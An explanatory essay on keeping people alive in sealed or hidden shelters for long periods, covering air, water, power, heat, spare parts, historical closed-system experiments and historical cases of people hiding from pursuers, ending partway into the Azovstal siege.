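These values are for an 82 kg man who exercises for half an hour a day. Ewert, Downs and Keener (2021), in *Developing a Daily Metabolic Rate Profile for Human Exploration Missions*, calculate that with the same exercise, a small astronaut would use 0.57 kg of oxygen a day and a large, very fit one 1.02 kg. Families in a shelter would probably use closer to the lower amount per person.

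| For one person | Public shelter, two weeks | Open-ended stay, per day | Open-ended stay, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 10,000 calories | 2,500 calories | 912,500 calories |
| Drinking water | 14 quarts (13 litres) | 2.5 litres | 910 litres |
| Oxygen used | From outside air | 0.82 kg | 300 kg |
| Carbon dioxide to remove | To outside air | 1.04 kg | 380 kg |

A year's oxygen for one person weighs more than the person, but the shelter programme supplied none because ventilation provided it. Without ventilation, a crowded shelter would have become dangerous within hours. The government's cost limits for new shelter space assumed 10 square feet of floor per person, which gives each person about 2.3 cubic metres of air under an eight-foot ceiling. If each person produced carbon dioxide at the astronaut's rate, its concentration would rise by about one percentage point an hour. The Office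 of Civil Defense expected symptoms to begin at 2 to 4 per cent, so people would feel ill after two to four hours. Above 10 per cent, they would lose consciousness. Oxygen would take about six hours to fall from 21 per cent to 14 per cent, when symptoms of oxygen shortage begin. Because carbon dioxide would cause symptoms first, the textbook treats its build-up as the main problem.

A modest flow of fresh air limits the buildup of carbon dioxide. One person breathes out about 24 litres of carbon dioxide an hour. If fresh air enters at 4.7 cubic metres an hour per person (about 3 cubic feet a minute) and stale air leaves at the same rate, the concentration settles at about half of one per cent.

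The same air carries away moisture and body heat. Each person gives off about 140 watts, and in hot weather a crowded shelter could need more air for cooling than for breathing. The Office of Civil Defense judged comfort by "effective temperature", which combines temperature, humidity and air movement. Most people could tolerate 78–85°F (26–29°C) on this scale for long periods, but above that range heat stress grew steadily worse and could kill.

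Adding ventilation to existing basements cost an average of about $12 per person sheltered, roughly five times as much as all the supplies, but it would have made room for another 31 million people. Some ventilation kits were pedal-powered, so they could work without electricity.

Filters mattered much less. The federal programme did not supply them, because fallout particles are heavy enough to settle on the ground and were unlikely to get indoors in harmful amounts. Some better-equipped shelters had filters anyway. As a filter collects dust, the fan has to work harder and less air comes through. The Office of Civil Defense thought two weeks of clogging would be tolerable if the filter started clean, and warned that high humidity could ruin a charcoal filter.

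During an open-ended stay, a group with spare fans and filters could keep ventilating its shelter for years, because the outside air will not run out. It would have to seal the shelter only if it could not clean that air, as might happen with some gases or germs, or if an enemy could attack through the intake.

### What sealing the shelter requires

Once the group closes the vents, it needs other ways to do everything the fresh air did. NASA's limits for a spacecraft cabin give an idea of the task. The one-hour average pressure of carbon dioxide must not exceed 3 millimetres of mercury, which is about 0.4 per cent of air at sea level. Relative humidity must stay between 25 and 75 per cent, and the temperature between 18 and 27°C.

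Oxygen can come from tanks or from splitting water into oxygen and hydrogen with an electric current. Producing 0.82 kg of oxygen a day this way uses about 0.92 kg of water, or 340 kg a year. The group then needs a safe way to use or get rid of the hydrogen, which can explode.

The simplest way to remove carbon dioxide is to blow air through lithium hydroxide, which reacts with the gas. But each kilogram of carbon dioxide uses up nearly 1.1 kg of the chemical, so one person would need more than 400 kg a year. The alternative is a reusable bed of material that traps the gas and releases it when heated or when the pressure around it drops. This bed needs power, valves and somewhere to send the gas.

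Each person also releases nearly 2 kg of water a day through their breath and skin, and more if they exercise hard. Unless something removes it, the water condenses on the walls and encourages mould. Running the air over a cold surface collects the water, which can be cleaned and drunk.

Finally, small amounts of other gases build up. Paint, plastics, batteries, cleaning fluids and human bodies all release chemicals that ventilation would normally disperse. A sealed room needs filters and catalysts to remove them, and instruments to detect a leak or the first products of a fire.

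### How well have closed systems worked?

Several projects have tried to support people with little or no exchange of air and water with the outside. Three used plants, while the International Space Station uses machines.

| System | People and duration | What it recycled | What it took from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS-3, Siberia | 3 people for 180 days, 1972–73 | Nearly all of the air, most of the water and part of the food | Dried meat, other food and electricity |
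| Biosphere 2, Arizona | 8 people for two years, 1991–93 | Water and about 80 per cent of the food | Oxygen, some food and electricity |
| Lunar Palace 1, Beijing | 4 people at a time for 370 days, 2017–18 | All of the oxygen and water and about 80 per cent of the food, according to the project | The remaining food and electricity |
| International Space Station | Usually 7 people, with crews replaced regularly | About 98 per cent of the water and some of the oxygen | Food, extra water, gases and parts |

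BIOS-3 was a set of steel chambers with a volume of 315 cubic metres at the Institute of Biophysics in Krasnoyarsk. The crew grew wheat and vegetables under xenon lamps, and at first also used tanks of chlorella, a single-celled alga. Researchers found that about 8 square metres of algae under bright light could absorb the carbon dioxide one person exhaled and supply the oxygen that person needed. The crew generally dried and stored its solid waste instead of returning it to the crops, so the operators had to provide replacement nutrients in advance.

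Plants can balance the air because photosynthesis is roughly the reverse of breathing. If people grow all their food and every leaf, stalk and waste product eventually rots or burns, the plants release as much oxygen as people, microbes and fires use. If people eat stored food, they use oxygen that no plant inside has replaced. The balance can also fail when something in the soil or the building takes up oxygen or carbon dioxide.

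That happened in Biosphere 2, a sealed glass complex of about 1.3 hectares with a farm, a small rainforest and an artificial ocean. Oxygen fell from about 21 per cent of the air to a little over 14 per cent in sixteen months, close to the level at which the Office of Civil Defense expected symptoms. In January 1993 the managers began pumping in oxygen. Microbes in the rich soil had been using oxygen faster than the plants could replace it. A matching rise in carbon dioxide would have revealed the cause, but the concrete had absorbed much of the carbon dioxide the microbes released.

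The building contained roughly 25,000 cubic metres of air for each person, about ten thousand times as much as each person had in the earlier calculation for a crowded shelter. This reserve gave the managers more than a year to notice the problem and find the cause. In a small bunker, a similar imbalance might have become dangerous within days or hours, so a small system needs closer monitoring and a ready supply of oxygen.

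Food was also short. The eight people farmed about 2,000 square metres, but pests and cloudy weather reduced their harvests, and they lost a lot of weight. They relied partly on food stored before the doors closed. A second crew of seven reported growing all its food in 1994, but a dispute over the project's management ended that mission after about six months.

Lunar Palace 1, at Beihang University, is the most encouraging of the plant-based tests. In 2014, three people lived there for 105 days, partly on mealworms that they fed with plant waste. In a later experiment, two crews of four took turns living there for a year, and the project reported recycling about 98 per cent of the material that people and plants used. No crew stayed inside for more than about 200 days without a break, and the teams could rely on Beijing for electricity, equipment and medical help. The test therefore shows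 that a well-supported system can run for a year, but it gives much less evidence about a group that has to maintain the system alone.

### Recycling on the space station

The space station's water system recycles moisture from the cabin air and urine from the toilets. One machine distils the urine, leaving a salty brine. Another, the brine processor, passes warm, dry air over the brine behind a membrane that lets water vapour through. Filters and a hot catalytic reactor then clean all the collected water, and the system adds iodine to stop microbes growing. NASA reports that adding the brine processor raised total water recovery from 93–94 per cent to 98 per cent.

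Even at 98 per cent recovery, a group that recycled its whole stock once a day and added nothing would lose half its water in 34 days. At 93.5 per cent, it would lose half in just over 10 days. In practice, food adds water, because it contains some already and the body produces more by burning it. Ewert and Stromgren calculate that a system like the station's could recover 5.33 kg of water a day for each person, slightly more than the 5.03 kg needed. But leaks, spacewalks, experiments and time lost to maintenance use up that margin, and the station has continued to need deliveries of water. A group on Earth would lose no water to spacewalks, but it would get less from its meals if it ate dry food.

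Oxygen is harder to recover. The station makes it by splitting water, which leaves hydrogen. A device called a Sabatier reactor can combine the hydrogen with carbon dioxide:

4 H₂ + CO₂ → 2 H₂O + CH₄

The water goes back into the system, but the methane (CH₄) carries away half of the hydrogen, leaving too little to treat all the carbon dioxide. By Ewert and Stromgren's figures, the reactor could return 0.47 kg of water per person per day, containing 0.42 kg of oxygen. That is just under half of the 0.89 kg of oxygen that their more active astronaut breathes. The rest leaves the station as carbon dioxide. NASA took the station's original reactor out of service in October 2017 after its performance declined. Without a working reactor, the station recovers none of the oxygen in the carbon dioxide.

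*Unveiling the System-of-Systems Complexity in Regenerative ECLSS* (Chen, Reuland and colleagues, 2025) describes how closely the station's machines depend on one another. In one module, if the unit that cools and dries the air fails, the crew must also shut down the equipment that removes carbon dioxide there. The crew keeps a spare fan and water separator for these units on board, but the heat exchanger is too big to keep a spare, so engineers on the ground watch for signs of wear and launch a replacement in time. Solid human waste is loaded into cargo craft that burn up in the atmosphere, rather than being recycled.

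NASA does not regard the problem as solved. *International Space Station as a Testbed for Exploration Environmental Control* (Brown, Toon and colleagues, 2026) describes continuing tests of life-support equipment on the station before crews depend on it in deep space. A shelter can more easily hold heavy, simple machines, large tanks and plenty of spare parts than a spacecraft can, and weightlessness doesn't complicate repairs. But if its occupants can't go out for supplies, they have the same problem as a crew on the way to Mars, possibly for much longer.

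### Parts, medicine and seed

If a shelter recycles its air and water, how long people can stay depends heavily on how long the machines keep working. A pump that fails on average once every two years, with a constant risk of failure, has about a 2 per cent chance of failing at least once in a two-week stay, so a shelter manager might reasonably carry no spare. Over ten years, the group should expect five failures. Because failures come at random, it would need nine spares to have about a 97 per cent chance of keeping a pump running for the whole stay.

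A system with ten different parts of this kind needs more spares of each, because nine of each give only about a 72 per cent chance that none of the ten types runs out. Twelve of each, or 120 in all, raise the chance to about 98 per cent, but no finite number is enough for a stay of unlimited length. The calculation assumes that parts do not age in storage, which is optimistic for rubber seals, batteries and some electronics.

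The group can reduce its need for spare parts by choosing parts that it can repair, using the same pump everywhere, or taking parts from machines that matter less. Beyond that, it has to make replacements. For a long mission, NASA's 2018 reference document lists deliveries, then limited remanufacturing, then local manufacture from local materials, and finally equipment so reliable that it needs no spares. Designers aim for such equipment, but a group could not buy it. A workshop can make brackets, pipes and simple valves, but computer chips, sensors and catalysts depend on long industrial supply chains. A group that expects to stay for decades would therefore do better with a system that can run without such parts.

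Medicine is harder to make than most machine parts. In 1963, medical kits designed for people without medical training cost 25 cents a person. They were plausibly adequate for two weeks, since many illnesses can wait that long for a doctor. In a stay of years, someone will probably need surgery, antibiotics or help with a difficult birth. During the first two weeks of the Biosphere 2 mission, a crew member lost the tip of a finger in a threshing machine and had to leave for surgery in a hospital. Many sealed tablets remain effective for years after their printed dates, but insulin does not keep nearly as well, especially without refrigeration. A person with type 1 diabetes may die within days or weeks of running out.

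Seed is easier to renew if the group chooses suitable crops. Wheat and beans mostly pollinate themselves, and growers can save part of each harvest to sow again. Other crops need insects or hand pollination with a brush, and most of the pollinating insects in Biosphere 2 died out. Many commercial varieties are hybrids, whose offspring vary and often yield less. Some seeds, such as onion, often lose much of their ability to sprout within a year or two unless kept cold and dry. A group would also need several varieties of its main crops, in case a disease destroyed one, and enough stored food to avoid eating the next season's seed.

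## Where would the power come from, and where would the heat go?

One person pedalling could ventilate a public fallout shelter for 100 people. If 100 people lived underground for years and grew all their food there, they would need nearly a megawatt of electricity. About nine-tenths of it would power lamps for the crops, and almost all of it would end up as heat. In a deep shelter, removing that heat could be harder than generating the power.

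### What a two-week shelter could do without

The Office of Civil Defense did not stock generators or emergency lighting, because it expected a large proportion of shelters to keep their mains electricity. Its 1967 textbook advised managers that, if the power failed, people could eat, use the toilet and clean by one to five footcandles of light (a well-lit business street had about 2.5). The biscuits needed no cooking. The textbook also suggested asking whoever read best in dim light to do the reading, and planning short periods of darkness to save batteries.

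At the ventilation rate used earlier, 100 people need about 470 cubic metres of fresh air an hour. Moving that much air through short ducts takes roughly 50 watts, which people could supply by taking turns pedalling. According to the textbook, bicycle-type generators could also supply dim light almost indefinitely.

People were the main source of heat, so in hot weather shelter managers were to stop all but vital activity. The earth around an underground shelter might keep it cool for a day or two, but then the temperature would rise rapidly.

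### A power budget for 100 people

A person who eats 2,500 calories a day gives off the same energy as heat, about 121 watts on average, so 100 people give off about 12 kW. (An astronaut who uses oxygen at NASA's reference rate gives off nearer 140 watts.)

Supplying air and water takes more power. Splitting enough water to provide oxygen for 100 people would use about 17 kW even if the equipment wasted no energy. A reasonable allowance is 40 kW, which includes realistic losses, carbon dioxide removal and water treatment. Another 50 kW would cover lighting, cooking, refrigeration and a workshop, which is about as much electricity per person as an average American household uses.

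Food dominates the budget because so little of the electricity reaches the plate. Good lamps turn about 60 per cent of their electricity into light. A well-run crop stores perhaps 5 per cent of that light as plant matter, and people can eat about half of the plant. Multiplying these gives

0.60 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.015

or 1.5 per cent. The result could easily be 1 or 2 per cent, depending on the crop and the lamps.

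| Use | Electricity for 100 people |
|---|---|
| Air and water | 40 kW |
| Lighting, cooking, refrigeration and workshop | 50 kW |
| Crops, if 2 per cent of the electricity becomes food energy | 600 kW |
| Crops, at 1.5 per cent | 800 kW |
| Crops, at 1 per cent | 1,200 kW |

With the middle figure for crops, the total is about 0.9 MW, or 9 kW a person. Estimates for farms in space vary far more widely. *Space Farm Electrical Requirements*, in the journal of the National Space Society, gives worst-case totals of 1 kW a person for very early settlements and 117 kW for well-developed food factories. Moving fluids is the main use of power in most of its scenarios. The calculation above counts only the lamps, but a real farm would also need pumps and fans, so 0.9 MW may be too low.

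Nearly all of this power becomes heat inside the shelter. The total already includes the 12 kW from people's bodies, because that energy came from light the crops stored. If cooling failed while the lamps stayed on, the air in a cavern 40 metres across would at first warm by about a degree a minute, though the walls and wet leaves would slow this. The lamps would therefore need a switch that turns them off automatically.

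The farm would help with water, however. If half the lamps' heat evaporated water from the leaves, the cooling system would collect about 14 tonnes of clean water a day, nearly 30 times what the group needs.

### Comparing the sources

The table shows what each source would need to supply 0.9 MW continuously. The quantities are rough and assume a good site.

| Source | Requirement for 0.9 MW | How long it could last | What it needs from outside |
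|---|---|---|---|
| Stored diesel | 2 million litres a year | Until the tanks are empty; untreated fuel also deteriorates within a few years | Air for the engines and an outlet for exhaust |
| Solar panels | About 2.6 hectares of panels, plus storage | 25 to 30 years, less for batteries and electronics | Open ground and clear skies |
| Wind | One 3 MW turbine, plus storage | 20 to 25 years | A tall exposed tower, large spare parts and a crane |
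| Hydropower | About 1.1 cubic metres of water a second, falling 100 metres | 50 years or more, with repairs | A reliable river and a clear intake |
| Geothermal | Wells into hot rock | Several decades, with new wells | Suitable geology and an outlet for roughly 7 MW of heat |
| Small nuclear reactor | One reactor and its backup | Two to eight years on one load of fuel | New fuel, specialist parts and an outlet for heat and waste |

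Diesel is a poor source of power for growing food. A year's supply of fuel would fill about four-fifths of an Olympic swimming pool. The engines would also use about 5,600 tonnes of oxygen a year, compared with 30 tonnes for the people, so they could not run in a sealed shelter.

The group would do much better to store food than to store diesel for growing it. About 27 tonnes of grain would supply 100 people with 2,500 calories a day for a year. Growing the same calories under lamps would take almost 1,500 tonnes of diesel, more than 50 times the weight. Grain for twenty years would weigh about 540 tonnes and take up roughly a third of the space of one year's diesel for the lamps. Diesel makes more sense as a backup for air, water and basic lighting. About 10,000 litres would supply 50 kW for a month.

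A good wheat field of about four hectares would feed 100 people and take up not much more land than the solar panels. People who can safely keep that many panels in the open can probably farm in the open too, unless cold, poor soil or contamination prevents it. In a nuclear winter, the soot that stopped the crops would also dim the panels.

Hydropower is the best choice for a long stay where the land allows it. Builders can put the turbines in a cavern, and their parts are large, simple and repairable. The river would also carry away the shelter's heat, since 0.9 MW of heat would warm a flow of 1.1 cubic metres a second by only about 0.2°C. But the intake must stay open to the surface, where ice or debris could block it, and someone must be able to clear it.

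### The reactor at Camp Century

A reactor needs neither sunlight nor a river, and its fuel takes up almost no space. The US Army tested one in the early 1960s at Camp Century, a research base in tunnels under the Greenland ice. Elmer Clark, who commanded the Army's Greenland research programme in the 1950s, reports the results in unusual detail in *Camp Century* (1965).

The PM-2A reactor produced 10 MW of heat at full power, from which the plant could supply the camp with 1.56 MW of electricity. One load of fuel lasted 17 months at full power. The Army boasted that 44 pounds (20 kg) of uranium replaced a million or more gallons of diesel, according to The Conversation's *The US Army tried mobile nuclear power at remote bases*. The claim holds up, because a diesel plant would have burned about 1.3 million gallons to match 17 months of the reactor's full output. But the uranium was 90 per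 cent enriched, according to ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Friday Matinee*. Such uranium can also be used in a bomb, and no government would sell it to a private group.

In 1962 the plant generated 5.4 million kilowatt-hours and used about half of that to run itself. While it was running, the camp received about 410 kW on average, or 2 kW each for some 200 men, whose food came from outside. At that rate, a shelter for 100 people would need 200 kW for everything except growing crops, which suggests that 90 kW may be too little. However, the camp also needed power to keep its pipes from freezing.

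The reactor needed a crew of 18, which would be nearly a fifth of a group of 100. A bearing probably failed in November 1960 and spread metal particles through the turbine's oil. The resulting faults stopped all electricity production three times between April and August 1961, for a total of 76 days. The longest stoppage lasted 30 days, long enough to kill most crops growing under lamps. The manufacturer's representatives supervised the repairs, and the camp had three 300 kW diesel generators as backup. In 1962 the plant was off line for a quarter of the year, mostly because crews were repairing the roof above it.

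The Army also disposed of waste in ways that a sealed group could not. It discharged about 178,000 litres of slightly radioactive water into the ice in 1962, and an agreement with Denmark required it to remove all solid waste from Greenland. Clark considered the reactor, which ran for 33 months, proof that soldiers could operate a nuclear plant at a remote base. It is good evidence for a base with supply convoys, but much weaker evidence for a group that cannot get help from the manufacturer.

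Newer reactors are designed to run longer with less attention. Westinghouse designed its eVinci microreactor to produce 5 MW of electricity for about eight years on one load of fuel, and another American company, Radiant, designed its Kaleidos to produce about 1 MW for five years. At the end of 2025, neither had powered a customer's site. Even if such a reactor works as intended, its owners will need a new one, or new fuel and the equipment to handle it, within ten years of starting it up.

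### Refuges that do not depend on the surface

*Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) considers how a small population could survive underground, underwater or in space and later rebuild civilisation. It calls complete isolation from the Earth's surface "surface-independence" and treats it as the gold standard. Such isolation would protect people from both the catastrophe and survivors outside who might harm them.

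They also want people to live in the refuge all the time, because nobody can be sure when a catastrophe will come. Others would need to be able to reach it, and it would have to be pleasant enough for people to choose to live there. It would need enough residents to repopulate the world, along with seeds, tools and libraries. The residents would monitor conditions outside to help them decide when to leave.

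Surface-independence is not the best standard for every catastrophe. *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* argues that in some cases a very remote island with underground or underwater shelters could protect people better than a surface-independent bunker on the mainland. Baum and the geographer Vanessa Adams later found that China and Western Australia were both successful refuges during the first two years of COVID-19, and concluded that a refuge may not need to be geographically isolated, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022). Places like these have open-air farms and an electricity grid, so they don't need to grow food under lamps.

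Baum and colleagues compare three ways to provide food in a refuge that cannot use the surface. Stored food could take up much of the space. Crops would help clean the air but could make the refuge more dependent on the surface. Chemical synthesis, which makes food without plants, would use less energy than photosynthesis, but people might enjoy the food less.

If synthesis turned an assumed 10 per cent of its electricity into food energy, feeding 100 people would take about 120 kW instead of 800 kW. People would still want vegetables for vitamins and variety. If they got a tenth of their calories from crops grown under lamps and the rest from synthesis, the whole shelter would need about 280 kW, less than a third of the original total.

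To make food this way without outside supplies, the group would have to start with carbon dioxide and water. Starting with petroleum is simpler. García Martínez, Alvarado and Denkenberger, in *Synthetic fat from petroleum as a resilient food for global catastrophes*, assess that process as a way to feed people if farming collapsed worldwide. In a sealed refuge, however, the stored petroleum would eventually run out. Paraffin wax keeps far longer than cooking oil, but turning it into safe food takes a chemical plant that someone must maintain. The group would also need other food, because people can't live on fat alone.

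### Rock, water and ice

An underground refuge also has to get rid of its heat. Baum and colleagues suggest sending it to the surface, into the surrounding rock or groundwater, or into a glacier.

Carrying 0.9 MW of heat to the surface in air that warms by 10°C would take about 75 cubic metres of air per second, more than 500 times the flow that 100 people need to breathe. Openings large enough for that flow would undo much of the shelter's isolation.

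Rock conducts heat slowly, so once the surrounding rock had warmed up, a cavern 40 metres across and 15°C warmer than the distant rock would lose only about 11 kW through its walls. That is slightly less than the heat from 100 people's bodies, without counting the lamps. Baum and colleagues propose a network of pipes to spread the heat through much more rock. If each metre of drilled hole could carry away 40 watts, the shelter would need more than 22 km of holes, spaced far enough apart not to heat one another.

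Flowing groundwater removes the heat with far less drilling, because the warmed water moves away and cold water replaces it. A flow of about 22 litres a second, warmed by 10°C, would carry away 0.9 MW of heat. The pumps would have to run continuously, and minerals in the water could gradually block the pipes.

Camp Century provides a test of ice as a heat sink. Steam from the reactor melted a well that supplied about 10,000 gallons (38,000 litres) of water a day, and Rodriguez (1963), in *Development of Glacier Subsurface Water Supply and Sewage Systems*, concluded that such wells could absorb a reactor's waste heat. The Army had installed a cooling system that worked this way in 1961, and in about two years it produced a pool of 20 million gallons (76,000 cubic metres), which Clark describes as fit to drink.

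But melting that much ice would have absorbed only about half a megawatt of heat. The reactor averaged more than 6 MW while it ran, so most of its heat probably left through the plant's air coolers. An underground farm giving off 0.9 MW would melt about 73,000 tonnes of ice a year, nearly as much as the whole pool. Ice can absorb heat on this scale for a long time if the cavity has room to grow.

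Snow that absorbs heat is a bad material to live in. Snow at −2°C deforms a hundred times as fast as snow at −40°C, and heat from buildings and machinery made the tunnels close several times faster than engineers had predicted. Keeping them open would have required cutting away about 15,000 cubic metres of snow a year. Warm sewage softened the snow under one tunnel until the floor sank more than a metre and crews had to remove two buildings. Clark estimated that such a camp could feasibly last roughly ten years at most.

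These figures cover only the heat released in the living quarters and the farm. If the power station is underground too, it would add its own waste heat. A modern reactor that turns a third of its heat into electricity would release 2.7 MW of heat in total to supply 0.9 MW of electricity, so it would need three times as much pipe or groundwater, or melt three times as much ice. The Camp Century plant would have released about 8 MW.

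### Does the plan assume that nobody is looking?

Baum and colleagues list secrecy among the qualities of a good refuge, as protection from populations left outside after the catastrophe. But several of their other recommendations would make a refuge hard to keep secret. Many people will know about a refuge before the catastrophe if it is always occupied, outsiders can reach it and people want to live there. For refuges in space, they suggest saving money by joining missions that governments or companies would fly anyway for science, politics or commerce, and those missions attract publicity.

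Putting a base underground does not hide it either. Tractors hauled 4,600 short tons of material across the ice to Camp Century in 1960 alone, although Clark lists easier camouflage among the advantages of building under the snow. According to the Nuclear Museum, the camp was publicly known, and its official purpose was scientific research.

Secrecy of this kind might be enough against hungry survivors on foot, who would have few means of searching. It would be less reliable against an adversary that could read old construction records or look for warm ground and water. A surface-independent refuge doesn't need supplies from outside, but it still has to release 0.9 MW of heat, which is a lot to conceal.

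People who expected a search would therefore have a reason to rely on stored food, which Baum and colleagues rate lower because it takes up space. With 20 years of grain stored, 100 people could live on roughly 90 kW of electricity and would produce about 100 kW of heat, including body heat. About 2.5 km of drilled holes could carry that heat into the rock.

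## What does a pursuer do that radiation does not?

Unlike fallout, a pursuer can search for people, learn from each group it finds, cut off what the others depend on, and deceive them. Three cases show how this affected people in hiding: a Japanese soldier on Guam, anti-Soviet partisans in Lithuania and Ukraine, and the Ukrainians besieged in the Azovstal steelworks. Those who stayed free longest were mostly alone or in very small groups, and they lived off the land or on food from helpers. They could not have rebuilt much afterwards.

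### Why hiding is less dependable than shielding

A thick wall blocks radiation equally well whether or not anyone knows people are behind it. American officials could therefore mark public shelters with yellow and black signs, which helped people find them.

Shielding can also fail partially. If a wall is half as good as its rating, the people behind it receive twice the dose, which they may well survive. A hiding place, by contrast, can protect people completely until a pursuer finds it and hardly at all afterwards. The pursuer then knows where they are, so they have to fight, surrender or move to another hiding place, if they have one.

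Even a small, steady risk of discovery adds up. At 1 per cent a month, a group would have a 30 per cent chance of staying hidden for ten years and about a 3 per cent chance of staying hidden for 28. For a 90 per cent chance of staying hidden for ten years, it would need a monthly risk below about one in 1,100.

A pursuer can also choose where to search, skipping empty fields and returning to places that look promising, whereas fallout lands wherever the wind carries it.

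A pursuer's ability to learn matters most when several groups are hiding. Suppose each of ten separate groups has a 20 per cent chance of being discovered in a given year. If the discoveries are independent, the chance of losing all ten that year is about one in ten million. If all ten shelters share a design, and finding one shows the pursuer how to find the rest, the chance of losing all ten is the chance that at least one is found, which is 89 per cent. Most real cases would fall between these two. Building more copies of a shelter therefore adds much less protection when one discovery endangers the others. With fallout, a leak in one shelter does not endanger the people in another.

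A pursuer can deliberately target a shelter's well or food store without getting through the walls, and thicker concrete does not help people who have run out of water. Fallout may also contaminate a well or keep people away from a food store, but only by chance.

Finally, a pursuer can lie. A faulty radiation meter may give a false reading, but nobody intends it to. People hiding from an enemy have to ask who sent each message and why, even when it comes from a friend.

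### Shoichi Yokoi on Guam

Shoichi Yokoi, a Japanese army sergeant, hid in the jungle on Guam, a Pacific island of about 540 square kilometres, for almost 28 years after American forces landed in July 1944. According to *WWII*, an article in the island's online encyclopedia, Guampedia, American soldiers and local patrols had killed almost 5,000 Japanese holdouts by September 1944. About 130 were left when the war ended in August 1945. Over the next three decades, 114 holdouts surrendered and their pursuers killed others.

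Yokoi began with nine companions. Patrols shot three of them, two left by choice, and quarrels split up the rest. By 1946 he was with two other men, and he later moved out of their shared cave after a disagreement about food. He spent three months digging his own cave, about seven feet underground, nine feet long and three feet high. The three agreed to limit their visits to avoid being noticed. The other two died in about 1964. They starved according to Guampedia, or died in floods according to the BBC's *Shoichi Yokoi, the Japanese soldier who held out in Guam* (2012). Yokoi then lived alone for eight years.

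Hiding limited what Yokoi could eat. In the early years the soldiers killed local cattle, but they moved deeper into the jungle for fear of patrols and hunters, and there they ate toads, eels and rats. Yokoi also caught shrimp, gathered coconuts, breadfruit and papayas, and wove cloth from bark fibre. He needed no deliveries, and doctors later found him slightly anaemic but otherwise fairly healthy, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Japanese WWII Soldier Who Refused to Surrender for 27 Years*.

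Two local men caught Shoichi Yokoi on 24 January 1972 by a river about four miles from the nearest village. They had come to check their fish traps and at first took him for a neighbour. They found him because he was out with his shrimp traps, not because they had discovered his cave. Feeding himself for 28 years must have required thousands of such trips.

Yokoi's case is weaker evidence about hiding from a determined search than its length suggests. Nearly all the killing took place in the first weeks, and the thousands who died in 1944 had gone into the same jungle. After 1945 the United States had little reason to hunt a few soldiers from a defeated army, and anyone who came out could expect to go home. Yokoi was still afraid to come out, although he had known since 1952 that the war was over. His last two decades in hiding therefore show a good deal about how one person can live in a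 jungle, but rather little about how long he could have evaded people who still badly wanted to find him.

### The partisan bunkers

The Soviet Union kept looking for the partisans hiding in Lithuania. When it reoccupied the country in the summer of 1944, thousands of men took to the forests, and by 1945 there were about 30,000 armed partisans, according to the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence's *War after war* (2022). Some fought in units of 200. In March 1945, about 120 partisans in and around two large bunkers held out for three days against a much bigger Soviet force, which destroyed both bunkers and killed more than half of the partisans. From the middle of 1946, the partisans operated in small teams and relied more on hiding.

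Historian Aistė Petrauskienė estimates that Lithuanian partisans probably used more than 10,000 bunkers over the whole war (National Museum of Lithuania, *Historian Aistė Petrauskienė on Living Partisan History*, 2025). Most were only about 150 cm high. The most convenient were on farms, where the owners provided food and warned of danger. When Soviet troops found a bunker on a farm, they often burned the farm and deported any surviving owners. Because of this threat to the farmers, the partisans moved mostly into the woods, further from their food.

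In western Ukraine, many partisans used bunkers only in winter. The CIA's *Subterranean Bunkers of the Ukrainian Underground Movement* (1950), an intelligence report based partly on interviews with former occupants, describes large bunkers for seven to nine men. The occupants stored food and water in the autumn, went in during December or January and stayed until about April, because footprints in the snow could lead troops to the door. Anyone who fell ill had to remain inside until spring, since a trip to a doctor might endanger everyone. Because the partisans knew roughly when the snow would melt, they could plan their stocks much as the American civil defence officials did, even in territory an adversary controlled.

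The Soviets changed their methods when those methods failed. In the summer of 1946, they sent 8,000 troops into a forest 45 km long and 7 km wide to find about 700 partisans. That was roughly 25 soldiers per square kilometre, but the partisans, who had three former forest rangers with them, saw the search parties coming and ambushed them. By early 1947 the Soviets were sending single agents to live in an area and win people's trust, which the CIA report calls the most successful method so far. In January 1947, informants gave away the hideout of the head of the Ukrainian underground's intelligence service (Burds 2001, *Gender and Policing in Soviet West Ukraine, 1944-1948*).

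The Soviets also learned from each find. In 1946 they discovered a bunker beside a brook and began searching all the brooks, so the partisans had to stop building near them. By 1948, one course for troops covered 76 types of bunker, and an office in Kyiv reportedly did nothing but compare bunkers and ways to detect them. The Soviets were still learning in the 1960s. Antanas Kraujelis, one of the last Lithuanian partisans, had a hideout of an unusual design under a relative's house, built in 1960. The KGB, the Soviet security service, found it in March 1965, and he killed himself after a gunfight. KGB officers in Moscow then used the bunker as an example in training recruits, according to LRT's *Researchers locate hideout of Lithuania's last anti-Soviet partisan* (2020).

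Casualty figures from Lithuania are consistent with this. By the Soviet security ministry's count, its side lost 2,626 people in 1947 and killed 1,540 partisans. In 1952 it lost 92 and killed 457. Better detection explains only part of this change, since by 1952 the surviving partisans were exhausted and avoided fights when they could.

Jonas Kadžionis and his wife Malvina lived for three years in a Lithuanian bunker two metres square and about a metre high, looked after by neighbours. Their son was born there in December 1950, and they soon had to send him away. *Jonas Kadžionis* (International Commission for the Evaluation of the Crimes of the Nazi and Soviet Occupation Regimes in Lithuania, 2018) gives his account of how their time in hiding ended. He wrote to his commander, not knowing that Soviet agents had captured the man. The agents had the commander reply with an invitation to a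 meeting in May 1953. The men who came greeted the couple as fellow partisans, and on the way to the supposed meeting they "arrested" Kadžionis for neglecting his duties. He let them tie his hands because he expected to explain himself to his own side.

The agents drew the couple out of the bunker by using their trust in their friends, so no search party had to find it. A false message that the danger is over could also draw people out of a shelter.

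More than 20,000 Lithuanian partisans died, most of them by the end of 1946, and organised resistance ended in 1953. The Ukrainian insurgency held out against German and then Soviet rule for about fourteen years, according to *The Insurgent Movement in Ukraine During 1940s-1950s*. A few individuals held out much longer. Soviet forces killed the last Lithuanian partisan in 1969, but they never caught Stasys Guiga, who died in hiding in 1986. Some bunkers also stayed hidden after the search ended. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reports that a landowner near the Lithuanian village of Kuršai told no one about a bunker until he was dying, long after the partisans had left it.

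### The siege of Azovstal

The shelters at Azovstal, an 11-square-kilometre steelworks in the Ukrainian port of Mariupol, were in a known location. The Soviet Union had built 36 of them for 12,000 people, according to Holod's *The heart of the war* (2022). After fighting broke out nearby in 2014, the managers repaired and stocked them. When Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, the shelters held enough food for thousands of people for several weeks. The managers expected the fighting to be short and invited employees to bring their families.

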